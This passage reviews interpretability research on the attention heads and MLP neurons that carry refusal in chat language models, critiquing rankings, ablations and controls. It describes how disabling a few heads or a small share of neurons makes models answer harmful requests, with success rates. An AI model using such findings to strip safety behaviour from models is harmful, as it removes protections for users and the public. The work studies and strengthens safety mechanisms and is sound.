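Early evidence came from patching experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat. The researchers wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests that all asked how to make something and differed only in the object, such as a virus in one set and a pie in the other. They scored refusal as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". Then they patched individual activations from a harmful request into a harmless one and measured each change in the score directly, without gradients.

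One of the formatting tokens after the instruction carried a strong refusal signal in the early and middle layers. Most of this signal came from attention heads, and the contributions of six heads exceeded the researchers' threshold. When the researchers patched only those six contributions into a request for a pie recipe, the model offered to help but warned against recipes that involve drugs or underage labour. When they amplified the contributions, the model refused outright. For example, it responded to a request about a teddy bear by objecting to the creation of a living being.

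The model still named the object it refused to help with, which suggests that these heads signal harm separately from the content of the request. In preliminary tests with other prompt formats, four heads appeared every time.

The experiment covers one model and one kind of harmful request. It shows that six heads can cause a refusal, at least when amplified. The researchers did not disable these heads on harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether refusal depends on them. They also reported no comparison with six random heads.

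### Flattening a head and shrinking it

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether refusal depends on particular heads. They disabled a head in one of two ways, both of which multiply one of its weight matrices by a number $\epsilon$ close to zero.

The first way changes the query or the key matrix, and so where the head attends. Let $z_{ij}$ be the raw attention score that position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$. Softmax turns these scores into weights, and when $\epsilon$ is tiny all the weights at a position become equal:

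$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\epsilon z_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{\epsilon z_{ik}}} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{i}$$

Zhou and colleagues call this undifferentiated attention. The flattened head still writes a vector to the residual stream, but the vector is now a plain average over all tokens so far. In a prompt of 60 tokens, a dangerous phrase of three tokens would get 5% of the weight at the last position, regardless of its content.

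The second way multiplies the value matrix by $\epsilon$. Because the value matrix is outside the softmax, this scales the head's output by $\epsilon$. The head attends to the same tokens as before but writes almost nothing, so this method is nearly identical to zero ablation.

Flattening therefore replaces a head's message with an uninformative one, while shrinking deletes the message. The two methods gave very different results.

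### Ships and Sahara

To rank heads for a single harmful query $q$, Zhou and colleagues compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after disabling each head $h$. The Safety Head ImPortant Score, or Ships, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

$$\text{Ships}(q,h) = \sum_{t} p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{p_{\setminus h}(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ in the intact model and $p_{\setminus h}(t)$ is its probability with the head disabled. The score is zero if disabling the head leaves the prediction unchanged, and it grows as the prediction changes more. Computing it takes one extra run of the model per head and no gradient.

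The formula has no term for refusal. Zhou and colleagues reason that a safety-trained model refuses harmful queries in highly consistent ways, so a departure from its usual prediction suggests a move towards compliance. But a head can also score highly if removing it only swaps one refusal opening for another. *SafeSeek* restates Ships as the fall in the probability of refusal, with any rise counted as zero. This is a different score from the original, and it would not pick out such heads.

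A second version of Ships looks for heads that matter across a whole set of harmful queries. For each query it takes the residual stream at the top layer and stacks the vectors into a matrix $M$. A singular value decomposition, $M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, sorts the variation in $M$ into components from strongest to weakest. The method keeps the first $r$ columns of $U$, repeats the procedure with head $h$ disabled, and adds up the principal angles between the two results:

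$$\text{Ships}(Q,h) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \arccos\,\sigma_k\!\left(U_{\theta}^{\top} U_{\setminus h}\right)$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of the product. With $r=1$ this is the ordinary angle between two lines. The sum is zero if disabling the head leaves the main structure of the representations unchanged. Since only harmful queries enter the calculation, this version too measures the size of a change without its direction.

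Heads may also work together. The Safety Attention Head AttRibution Algorithm (Sahara) builds a group one head at a time. At each step, it tries every remaining head and adds the one that gives the group the largest dataset-level score. Choosing three of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7b-chat this way takes about 3,000 trials, compared with about 178 million to test every group of three. Sahara can miss two heads that compensate for each other, because disabling either one alone changes little.

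Neither version of Ships requires the model to generate an answer. Zhou and colleagues say their method takes 6 GPU hours, compared with an estimated 850 for generating full answers after each ablation.

### Disabling one head or several

In an ICLR 2025 oral paper, Zhou and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, two chat models built on the same base model. They used harmful requests from the public collections AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Malicious Instruct. When they flattened the head with the highest Ships score for each query, the average share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 4% to 64% for Llama-2 and from 27% to 55% for Vicuna.

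In that test, the chosen head could differ from query to query. The dataset-level score picks the same heads for every query and worked about as well in Llama-2. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of JailbreakBench requests that Llama-2 answered.

| Heads disabled | Same heads for all queries, flattened | Same heads for all queries, shrunk | Heads chosen per query, flattened | Heads chosen per query, shrunk |
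|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +58 | −1 | +62 | +3 |
| 2 | +65 | 0 | +46 | +18 |
| 3 | +68 | −1 | +39 | +41 |
| 4 | +62 | 0 | +52 | +45 |
| 5 | +63 | 0 | +52 | +44 |

For heads chosen across the dataset, flattening three had the largest effect. With larger groups the model began to produce nonsense, which Zhou and colleagues count as a failure to answer. Three heads make up about 0.018% of the model's parameters. Earlier methods that located safety in neurons, layers or parts of weight matrices had to modify 3 to 5% of the parameters for a similar or smaller effect. The effect was smaller in Vicuna, where flattening one head added 24 points on JailbreakBench and 13 on Malicious Instruct.

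In a further test with Llama-2's official system prompt, the intact model answered none of the harmful requests, but after flattening it answered more than 30%. In another test, the model had to begin its answer with agreement. The intact model often corrects itself partway through such an answer, but it still answered 35 to 47% of the requests, depending on the collection. Flattening raised this to between 68 and 76%, so the head seems to matter beyond the first few words of a refusal.

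Safety training may not have created these heads. The ten highest-scoring heads in Llama-2 and Vicuna overlapped substantially, although the two models were fine-tuned differently. Zhou and colleagues also put the base model's attention weights into the chat model, which still refused nearly as often as before. They conclude that much of the attention mechanism behind refusal forms during pre-training.

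The results for shrinking are harder to fit into this account. If refusal needed a head's contribution, deleting it should break refusal, yet shrinking the heads chosen across the dataset had no effect. Zhou and colleagues suggest that redundancy in the model lets a head's influence persist after its removal, so some safety heads wrongly appear unimportant under this method. Self-repair would fit this explanation if later components can make up for a missing signal but not for a misleading one. Alternatively, the flattened head may disrupt computations that would have run well enough without it. The two methods' top-ten lists barely overlapped, so which heads count as "safety heads" depends on the method.

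### Whether a flattened head damages reading in general

A head that averages over all tokens might garble the prompt for later layers, particularly if it lies in an early layer, as the most important head in Llama-2 does. The model might then fail to refuse only because it misread the request. Zhou and colleagues' scoring makes this worry more serious, because it would count a fluent reply to a misread question as an answer. They used string matching, which counted any text as an answer if it contained no refusal phrase, ran to at least 32 tokens and did not repeat itself. But the list of refusal phrases was long and included words such as "however", "illegal" and "responsible", so it must also have classed some harmful answers as refusals.

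There is good evidence that the ablation does not damage the model generally. The researchers flattened each of the 1,024 heads in turn, and flattening most of them barely changed the share of harmful requests the model answered, so loss of focus in an arbitrary head is not enough to stop the model refusing. They also ran the ablated model on five standard tests, including BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. If the model could no longer read its prompt, its scores would have dropped sharply, but they fell only a little and were typically higher than after compression by two established pruning methods.

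These tests could miss a narrower kind of damage. The model only has to choose among given answers, which may require less precise reading than working out what an open-ended request is for. Applying a harm classifier to the ablated model's answers would be more informative than string matching, because it would show whether the model gives the harmful content requested. Deleting heads outright would also help, because it leaves no averaged vector in the residual stream to disrupt later layers.

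### Ranking heads by the refusal direction

A later method does both. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* introduced Refusal Direction-Guided Safety Head Ablation, or RDSHA, which scores each head by how much it writes along the refusal direction at the last token:

$$s_h = \left|\hat r^{\top} o_h\right|$$

where $o_h$ is the head's output. This is the absolute value of the head's direct contribution, which takes no gradient to compute. For each prompt, RDSHA ranks all heads, sets the outputs of the top $n$ to zero and lets the model answer. The classifier Llama Guard 3 then decides whether the answer is harmful.

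The experiments used the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-7B and Qwen2-7B, with 50 AdvBench prompts and no system prompt. In each model, removing a moderate number of heads substantially raised the share of harmful answers. After losing 50 of its 1,024 heads, or about 5%, Llama-3 gave a detailed answer to a request it had previously refused. Examples from the other models involved removing 20 to 40 heads. In Llama-2, several heads ranked near the top for all 50 prompts, so the ranking does not simply reflect the wording of each request.

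"A few" here means tens of heads, which helps reconcile RDSHA with the weak effect of shrinking. Zhou and colleagues deleted at most five. When they picked heads separately for each query, as RDSHA does, deleting one head added only 3 points on JailbreakBench, while deleting three or more added over 40. Deletion seems to work once enough of the relevant heads are gone, as one would expect if they partly duplicate each other.

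RDSHA's success is also somewhat expected, because removing the heads with the largest positive contributions must lower the projection onto $\hat r$ unless other components compensate. The method resembles Arditi and colleagues' removal of the refusal direction, but it acts on only some of the heads. Because RDSHA uses absolute values, it also removes heads that write strongly against refusal, which should weaken the effect.

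Removing around 200 heads made outputs very short or incoherent. Qwen began to fail differently, replying that it was not sure what the user meant. Such replies rose from 4% of its output with 100 heads removed to 46% with 200. The researchers attribute them to confusion, not to a recovery of safety. The paper reports no test with random heads, so some of the rise in harmful answers when fewer heads were removed could also come from general damage.

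Arditi and colleagues had used a similar ranking for a different purpose. They took the eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction on harmful instructions and examined how they responded when the instruction was followed by an adversarial suffix, a string of text that stops the model refusing. The heads' attention shifted from the instruction to the suffix, and their contributions fell sharply. Random suffixes had a much smaller effect on the contributions. Refusal thus weakened as these heads attended less to the harmful text, but the experiment did not disable the heads.

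### Early heads and late heads

RDSHA finds its heads mostly in the middle and upper layers, whereas Sahara, according to the RDSHA paper, finds them mainly in early layers. *ASGuard* (2025) reran Sahara with its default settings and found important heads in both early and late layers. But it marked every head that scored above zero, a low threshold for a score that measures any change in representation.

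The two lists could still belong to one mechanism. *From Detection to Refusal* separates detection heads, which respond to harmful content, from refusal heads, which write along the refusal direction. In six models, the researchers swapped only the detection heads' outputs between harmful and neutral prompts and measured how much the refusal heads contributed to the refusal direction. Both swaps had an effect in five of the models. Using neutral-prompt outputs during a harmful prompt closed 19.5 to 34.6% of the gap in that contribution between the two kinds of prompt, and using harmful-prompt outputs during a neutral prompt closed 39.4 to 70.6%.

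Since nothing upstream changed, the refusal heads must have responded to the detection heads' output. This explains how a ranking by projection could miss an early head that matters. But the detection heads account for less than half of the signal on harmful prompts, so the refusal heads must also respond to other inputs.

### Heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied why many reasoning models comply with requests that they seem to recognise as harmful. These models write out a chain of thought before they answer. The researchers trained a linear probe on the last layer's hidden state at the final token, with refused AdvBench requests as positive examples and answered harmless requests as negative ones, then applied it at every token of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score climbed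 to a plateau similar to that of well-aligned models, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, where a fixed template closes the chain of thought. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff.

The template tokens are the same for every request, so the information that causes the drop must reach them through attention. To find the heads responsible, Yin and colleagues fed each head's output at the cliff into the probe on its own:

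$$s_h = w^{\top} o_h + b$$

The scores again measure each head's direct contribution. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, had strongly negative scores, and the researchers named them refusal suppression heads.

Setting these heads' outputs to zero made the models safer. Removing 10% of heads more than doubled the probe's refusal score on JailbreakBench. Removing 3% brought the share of answers that the classifier LlamaGuard-4 judged harmful below 10%. For comparison, two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had given harmful answers to 31 and 32% of JailbreakBench requests. The researchers rescaled the remaining activations to keep their size stable. They did not generate answers with 10% of heads removed because the text might have become incoherent.

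This result strengthens the case for specialised heads because the ablation restores refusal. In the experiments of Eswar and colleagues, random damage made Llama-3.1-8B refuse less, so damage is a less likely explanation. However, removing negative contributions raises the probe's score almost by construction. A harm classifier also counts a broken answer as safe, and Yin and colleagues report neither a random-head control nor over-refusal after the ablation. Their probe may respond to harmful content more than to refusal, because all its positive examples were harmful requests and all its negative examples were harmless ones. Yin and colleagues note that removing a head may harm other abilities, since its output can mix signals for several tasks, and that self-repair can mask part of the ablation's effect.

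Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found heads that support refusal in Qwen3-4B, a model whose reasoning users can switch off. The model gave harmful responses to 22.9% of harmful requests with reasoning on and 15.4% with it off. When reasoning is off, the prompt template contains an empty space where the chain of thought would be. Yan and colleagues used attention patterns alone, with no gradient or projection, to select heads that attend strongly to this space on harmful inputs. Most of the influential heads were in lower layers. Removing the selected heads lowered a probe's refusal score more than removing random heads did.

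### Knowledge refusals and safety refusals

Chat models also decline questions because they lack the knowledge to answer them. If a few heads carry refusal in general, they should be active in these refusals as well as in safety refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds using 213 purpose-built sets of four closely matched prompts. One set asks for the phone numbers of a fictional character, a private neighbour, the Library of Congress and a building's management office. The model should refuse the first for lack of knowledge and the second for safety, and the last two are their answerable controls.

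For each kind of refusal, they averaged the difference in the residual stream between the refused prompts and their controls. The two resulting directions were similar, with a peak cosine between 0.70 and 0.79 across six models. The researchers took the direction halfway between them as the common refusal direction $\hat d$. They then scored each head by how much its output along a chosen direction rises from control to refusal:

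$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left(o_h(x_i^{\text{refused}}) - o_h(x_i^{\text{control}})\right)^{\top}\hat d$$

This has the same form as attribution patching, but with a fixed direction in place of the gradient. Most heads scored close to zero for both kinds of refusal, and many of the stronger heads scored highly for both.

Son and colleagues ran the ablation tests on versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. In all three, removing the five highest-scoring heads lowered the projection onto the common direction more than removing random heads did, which they sampled 20 times. Patching the same five heads into control prompts raised the projection more than patching random heads did. The tests address both necessity and sufficiency, but only for the projection, because they did not count refusals after removing heads.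 They also do not claim to have found a complete circuit.

They also tested ten heads chosen for a direction specific to knowledge refusals. Removing these heads generally reduced that signal more than removing random heads did, but in Gemma it shifted the signal the other way on safety prompts. The common heads were in the last fifth of the layers in Llama and Qwen, but were spread across early and middle layers in Gemma. Late MLP blocks also contributed to the knowledge-specific signal, so heads do not account for all of it.

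### What the rankings were tested against

None of these head rankings uses a gradient. A model has only about a thousand heads, so researchers can measure each one directly. The studies differ more in their outcomes and controls than in how they rank heads.

| Study | Basis of the ranking | Models | Harmful or refused prompts | Outcome | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Change in predictions or representations after ablation | Llama-2-7b-chat, Vicuna-7b | AdvBench, JailbreakBench, Malicious Instruct | Requests answered | Every head flattened singly |
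| *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* | Projection onto refusal direction | Two Llama and two Qwen chat models | 50 from AdvBench | Harmful answers | None reported |
| Yin and colleagues | Linear refusal probe | Reasoning models | JailbreakBench, WildJailbreak | Probe score, harmful answers | None reported |
| Yan and colleagues | Attention to empty reasoning space | Qwen3-4B | HEx-PHI | Probe score | Random heads |
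| Son and colleagues | Projection of difference from control | Tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B | 213 matched sets | Projection | Random heads |

The studies in the table that compare groups of chosen heads with random groups measure only an internal score. Other studies count harmful answers after removing groups of heads, but they report no random groups for comparison. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) compares chosen and random heads by their effect on refusals. It reports that intervening in eight heads of Llama-3-8B changed the model's refusals drastically, while intervening in random heads had little effect. However, the intervention adds a signal to the heads instead of removing their output.

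The sweep of single heads by Zhou and colleagues is better than a random sample because it covers the whole model. RDSHA removes tens of heads at once, and nobody has ruled out that any 50 heads from the same layers would do similar harm. A layer-matched control would settle this. The question matters because *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that patching one head at a time seldom flips a refusal, even though flattening one head was enough to break refusal in Llama-2.

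## The case that a few neurons carry refusal

MLP neurons cannot move information between tokens, but once attention heads have moved a harm signal to the last token, neurons can use it to make refusal more likely. If a small set of neurons produces most of this effect, disabling that set should break refusal even with every head intact.

### Pruning weights and comparing models in 2024

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the individual weights that Llama-2-chat needs in order to refuse. They collected refusals that the 7B model gave to 420 harmful AdvBench requests, and took as their score the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the negative log-probability of the refusal text given the request. Each weight then received an importance score called SNIP, which comes from earlier work on pruning networks:

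$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

This score is a first-order estimate of how much the loss changes when the weight becomes zero, just as gradient times activation is for a neuron. Without the absolute value, the scores of all the weights in a neuron's row of $W_{\text{down}}$ add up to that neuron's gradient times activation, summed over tokens. Taking the absolute value stops opposing weights from canceling, so a neuron can have many high-scoring weights but little net effect.

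Pruning the highest-scoring weights ended refusal, but it also cut average accuracy on six standard tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. A model needs grammar and comprehension to write a refusal, so many of these weights serve other purposes too. Wei and colleagues therefore scored the weights again on ordinary instructions and answers, and spared those that ranked highly there:

$$S = S^{\text{safety}} \setminus S^{\text{utility}}$$

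Pruning the remaining weights, less than 3% of the total, made the model answer nearly all harmful requests while accuracy stayed above 0.5. Any response without a typical refusal phrase counted as an answer.

Wei and colleagues call single weights "neurons", which makes the result look more local than it is. Three per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 200 million weights. Because the method ranks weights separately within each row of a matrix, the pruned weights are scattered across the network and probably affect most MLP neurons.

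Two comparisons by Wei and colleagues do point towards the MLP layers. Weights important for safety overlapped less with weights important for general ability in MLP layers than in attention layers. They also pruned between 10 and 300 attention heads, chosen by how well a linear probe on each head's output could tell harmful from harmless instructions. At the same level of model accuracy, this weakened refusal less than pruning weights did. More than half of the 1,024 heads gave probe accuracies above 0.95, so high probe accuracy is weak evidence that refusal depends on a head.

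In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ranked MLP neurons, which are neurons in the sense used here, by comparing two versions of each model instead of two kinds of prompt. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to follow instructions, then trained each one further to prefer harmless answers. They ran both versions on the same text and scored each neuron by the root mean square difference between its activations in the two versions across the response tokens.

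The researchers tested the ranking by copying the top neurons' activations from the safer model into the less safe one while it wrote an answer. Ordinary patching affects one prediction, so to patch a whole answer they reran the safer model on the growing text before each new token. This kept its activations matched to what the less safe model had written so far.

Patching about 20,000 neurons (5.7% of the total in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma) let the less safe version recover more than 90% of the safer version's score from a model trained to grade harm. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the later conference version, also reports that patching about 5% of neurons recovers over 90% of safety. A stricter measure is how much of the safer version's improvement over the less safe one patching recovers. On BeaverTails, the main test set, patching recovered all of it in Llama-2,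 97% in Mistral and 81% in Gemma. On HarmBench it recovered between 71% and 82%.

Chen and colleagues found that random neurons matched by layer had no effect, and that the neurons identified in training runs with five random seeds overlapped by more than 95%. But their safety training could only rescale MLP activations, so any change it made had to act through MLP neurons. The experiment shows that the change is concentrated in a minority of neurons, but it doesn't show that neurons matter more than heads. It also tests only sufficiency, because it adds safe activations to a less safe model instead of removing neurons from a safe one.

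Chen and colleagues found that the top neurons' output vectors promote words with no obvious connection to safety, such as food words, conjunctions and closing brackets. Many of these neurons also ranked highly when the researchers trained for helpfulness instead. Copying the helpful model's activations into the shared neurons of the safe model made the safe model more helpful and less safe, so the same neuron may serve both aims, depending on how active it is.

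Estimates of the proportion of safety neurons have since fallen. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, put it at under 1%, and several 2026 studies work with about 0.15% or less.

### Neurons and residual-stream coordinates

Neurons are better to rank than the individual coordinates of the residual stream, because those coordinates are largely a matter of convention. Suppose we rotate the stream by replacing every vector $x$ with $xQ$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix. To compensate, we replace each matrix $W$ that reads from the stream with $Q^{\top}W$, and each one that writes to it with $WQ$. The model computes exactly the same outputs, because $xQ\,Q^{\top}W = xW$, but each coordinate is now a mixture of the old ones. Normalisation does not prevent this, since rotation preserves a vector's length and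 we can fold any learned scaling of coordinates into the next matrix.

The same trick fails for neurons because SiLU and the product in a gated block act on each entry separately, so no later matrix could undo the effect of rotating the entries beforehand. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a set of coordinates a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes features more likely to line up with it.

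They tested whether this matters in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences where the model must choose a verb that agrees with its subject. They kept the highest-scoring units, replaced all others with their averages, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They needed about 100 times fewer units when they used neurons than when they used the coordinates that the MLP block writes to the residual stream. When they ranked neurons by RelP instead of integrated gradients, about 200 were enough to reproduce the preference almost completely, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of it. With this ranking, they needed about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features, and using neurons doesn't require training an autoencoder.

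The two kinds of coordinate differ in degree. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) matched single coordinates of one model's hidden states with those of another. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models. Hidden-state coordinates therefore carry some meaning of their own, though less than the best rotation could give them.

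Subject-verb agreement is a much narrower task than refusal, so we can't predict from those 200 neurons how many refusal depends on. But the result encouraged researchers to look for refusal in small sets of neurons.

### A tenth of a per cent of neurons

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, cite it as their reason for working with neurons. Their method, contrastive neuron attribution, records every neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt and subtracts the average on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones:

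$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} s_j(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} s_j(x)$$

Contrastive neuron attribution then selects the 0.1% of neurons with the largest $|\delta_j|$, which would be 350 in a model with 350,208 neurons, leaving out those that are highly active on almost any prompt. Unlike attribution patching, it doesn't multiply this kind of difference by a gradient, so it can select a neuron that reacts strongly to harmful prompts but has no influence on refusal.

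Herring and colleagues selected neurons using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, set those neurons to zero, and measured the refusal rate on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful prompts.

| Instruct model | Refusal rate, intact | Refusal rate, ablated | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90% | 34% | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84% | 47% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 34% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% | 18% | 79% |
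| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93% | 12% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 58% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 8% | 90% |

Refusal fell in every model, and by more than half in six of the eight. It fell less in the two 3B models, and Qwen2.5-3B still refused most of the requests. Size alone does not explain this, since the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B lost nearly all of its refusals. The ablated models stayed within one point of their original accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and rarely produced repetitive text.

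The refusal rates come from a keyword classifier. The change was smaller on StrongREJECT, which uses a model to grade how far a response actually complies with a harmful request. Scores rose by an average of 6% in the Llama models and 31% in the Qwen models, so many of the responses no longer classified as refusals, particularly from Llama, must have offered little harmful help.

The baselines are also unstable. The intact Llama-3.2-1B refused 90% of requests in the first set of runs but only 43.4% in the second. Herring and colleagues attribute such differences to using fewer prompts to select neurons in the second set. But the choice of neurons to ablate cannot affect the intact model's refusal rate, so something else must have differed between the runs.

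The ablation experiment has no random-neuron control. This matters most for Llama-3.1-8B, where Eswar and colleagues found that zeroing random weight rows lowered the refusal rate.

### Fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, provide that control for a much smaller set of neurons. Like Eswar and colleagues, they score safety at the output by subtracting the logits for compliance openings from the logits for refusal openings, and they call this score the logit gap. Ignoring the final normalisation, the gap is the projection of the last residual-stream vector onto a fixed direction $d$ determined by the matrix that produces the logits.

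Their ranking needs two forward passes per prompt and no gradient. The first pass runs a harmful prompt $x$. The second runs a slightly altered version $\tilde x$, in which scrambled spelling disrupts the model's recognition of the harmful keywords while a person can still read them. The score of neuron $j$, with output vector $w_j$, is

$$I_j = \underbrace{(d^{\top} w_j)}_{\text{coupling}}\;\underbrace{\big(s_j(\tilde x) - s_j(x)\big)}_{\text{response}}$$

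The coupling depends only on the weights and measures how strongly the neuron pushes towards refusal per unit of activation. The response measures how much the alteration changed the activation. If a neuron has a coupling of 0.5 and its activation falls from 6 to 2, its score is 0.5 × (−4) = −2, so the alteration lowered the logit gap by 2 through this neuron. A neuron ranks highly only if it both reacts to the harmful wording and writes to the logits, whereas contrastive neuron attribution checks only for the reaction.

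The score measures the change in a neuron's direct contribution, so it favours late layers and misses neurons that act through later components. Liu and colleagues used 16 harmful prompts to select 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B (0.014% of the total), all in the last fifth of the network. They report the following tests.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Ablating the 50 neurons | Logit gap falls by 64% |
| Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers | Gap rises by 0.2% |
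| Ablating 50 random neurons from early layers | Gap falls by 0.7% |
| Copying the 50 activations from harmful into benign prompts | Accounts for 89.5% of the gap; 6 of 6 prompts refused |
| Restoring the 50 original activations on altered prompts | Recovers 107.7% of the original gap |

The necessity result held up on new data. On 200 HarmBench prompts not used to select the neurons, ablating the selected neurons lowered the gap by 56.6%, while ablating random ones again made almost no difference. When Liu and colleagues split the prompts in half and selected 50 neurons from each half separately, the two sets shared 47 neurons. The effect also depends on ablating neurons together. On HarmBench, ablating the top 10 lowered the gap by only 1.8%, but ablating the top 20 lowered it by 39.7%.

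The sufficiency result rests on much less evidence. The model refused all six benign prompts tested when the neurons were set to their values from a harmful prompt. Six successes in six trials are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%, and six prompts cannot cover many topics or styles of request.

Later components did not make up for the missing neurons. Based on the sum of the 50 neurons' direct contributions, ablation should have lowered the projection onto $d$ by 38.5, and the measured fall was 37.9. Self-repair, in which later components compensate for ablated ones, would have made the measured fall smaller. These neurons are so close to the output that few later components could compensate, which may be why the ablation works so well.

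A lower logit gap does not necessarily mean a lower refusal rate. After falling 64%, the gap is still positive on average, so refusal openings still score higher than compliant ones. Ablation changed the form of the response on 80% of 520 AdvBench prompts, most often from a stock refusal to a warning about harm, but Liu and colleagues classed only three responses as harmful compliance. Yet on the 16 selection prompts, they counted 12 of 14 refusals as turning into compliance in a test that generated 60 tokens. The two counts evidently use different standards for compliance.

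The result also depends on the model. Ablating 50 neurons lowered the gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. In the Llama models, gradient-based rankings found more effective neurons than perturbation probing did.

### Neurons shared across languages

A model may recognise harmful requests by their wording in one language, so neurons that matter in several unrelated languages are better candidates for a general mechanism. In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) searched for such neurons in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ranked coordinates inside the feed-forward blocks by how much more active they were on unsafe prompts than on safe ones, both in absolute terms and relative to their normal variation. They ranked them separately in English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali, took the top 5,000 in each language, and kept only those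 on all six lists.

About 1,050 coordinates remained in Qwen (0.12% of those analysed) and 1,350 in Llama (0.15%). Judging from these percentages, the analysed coordinates seem to be the outputs of $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{gate}}$. Setting a coordinate of either output to zero silences the corresponding MLP neuron, so the coordinates are close to neurons as defined here.

Silencing the shared neurons raised the average success rate of harmful requests from 16.4% to 69.1% in Qwen and from 26.5% to 71.6% in Llama. Silencing the same number of random neurons in each projection gave rates of 17.6% and 24.2%. Silencing all 5,000 neurons on a language's own list added only 5 to 8 points more than silencing the shared set, so most of the effect comes from the neurons that the languages share.

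This is stronger evidence than any of the head studies provide, because it combines a count of successful harmful requests with a layer-matched control. It also makes general damage an unlikely explanation in Llama-3.1-8B, at least for ablations of this size. But the method selects neurons that respond to unsafe content, so ablating them may stop refusal only because the model no longer detects the harm that would trigger it.

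*Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with some of the same researchers, used "neurons" to mean rows and columns of attention matrices. Masking the neurons that mattered for safety in each language raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a multilingual version of AdvBench from 15.6 to 41.5% in Qwen3-8B and from 30.2 to 67.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, while random masking barely changed it. Masking small sets of units in the attention blocks can evidently break refusal in the same two models, so success with MLP neurons does not show that refusal depends on MLP neurons alone.

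*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026), a study from Apple, ranks neurons by gradient and activation together and reports that a single neuron is enough to gate refusal in seven models.

### Pretraining or alignment training

Chen and colleagues favour the view that alignment training, which teaches a model to refuse, repurposes neurons that already exist after pretraining rather than creating new ones. Patching activations from their safety-trained models into the base models made the base models safer, even though these had never learned to follow instructions. Training with different seeds also led to nearly the same neurons, as one would expect if pretraining had already determined which neurons were suitable. However, both results come from training that could only rescale existing neurons, not rebuild them.

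Herring and colleagues compared base models with instruct models that had been through their developers' full training. In both, the neurons that best separated harmful from harmless prompts lay mostly in the last layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the final three layers held 82% of the top 200 neurons in the base model and 87% in the instruct model. This pattern is not specific to safety, because neurons that distinguish capital cities or singular from plural subjects also cluster in the last layers.

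Alignment training replaced most of the individual neurons in the top 200. Only 17 were the same in the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and 28 in Qwen2.5-3B. Both overlaps are still far larger than expected by chance. The last three layers of Llama-3.2-1B contain about 24,600 neurons, so two random selections of 200 from them would share fewer than two on average.

The neurons also had different effects in base models, where ablating or amplifying them changed the topic or phrasing of the output, but amplification never produced a refusal. Herring and colleagues conclude that alignment training turns an existing ability to tell prompts apart into a mechanism for refusing. The results are less clear for the largest base model, Qwen2.5-72B. Before ablation, the keyword classifier already counted its responses to 35.4% of harmful prompts as refusals. Ablation lowered this to 21.2%,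 a larger relative fall than in the instruct version of Qwen2.5-3B.

In the Qwen3 base models that *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* examined, the refusal neuron's activation also largely separated harmful from harmless prompts before alignment training. This fits the account of Herring and colleagues, since a neuron's activation can differ between two kinds of prompt without making the model refuse either.

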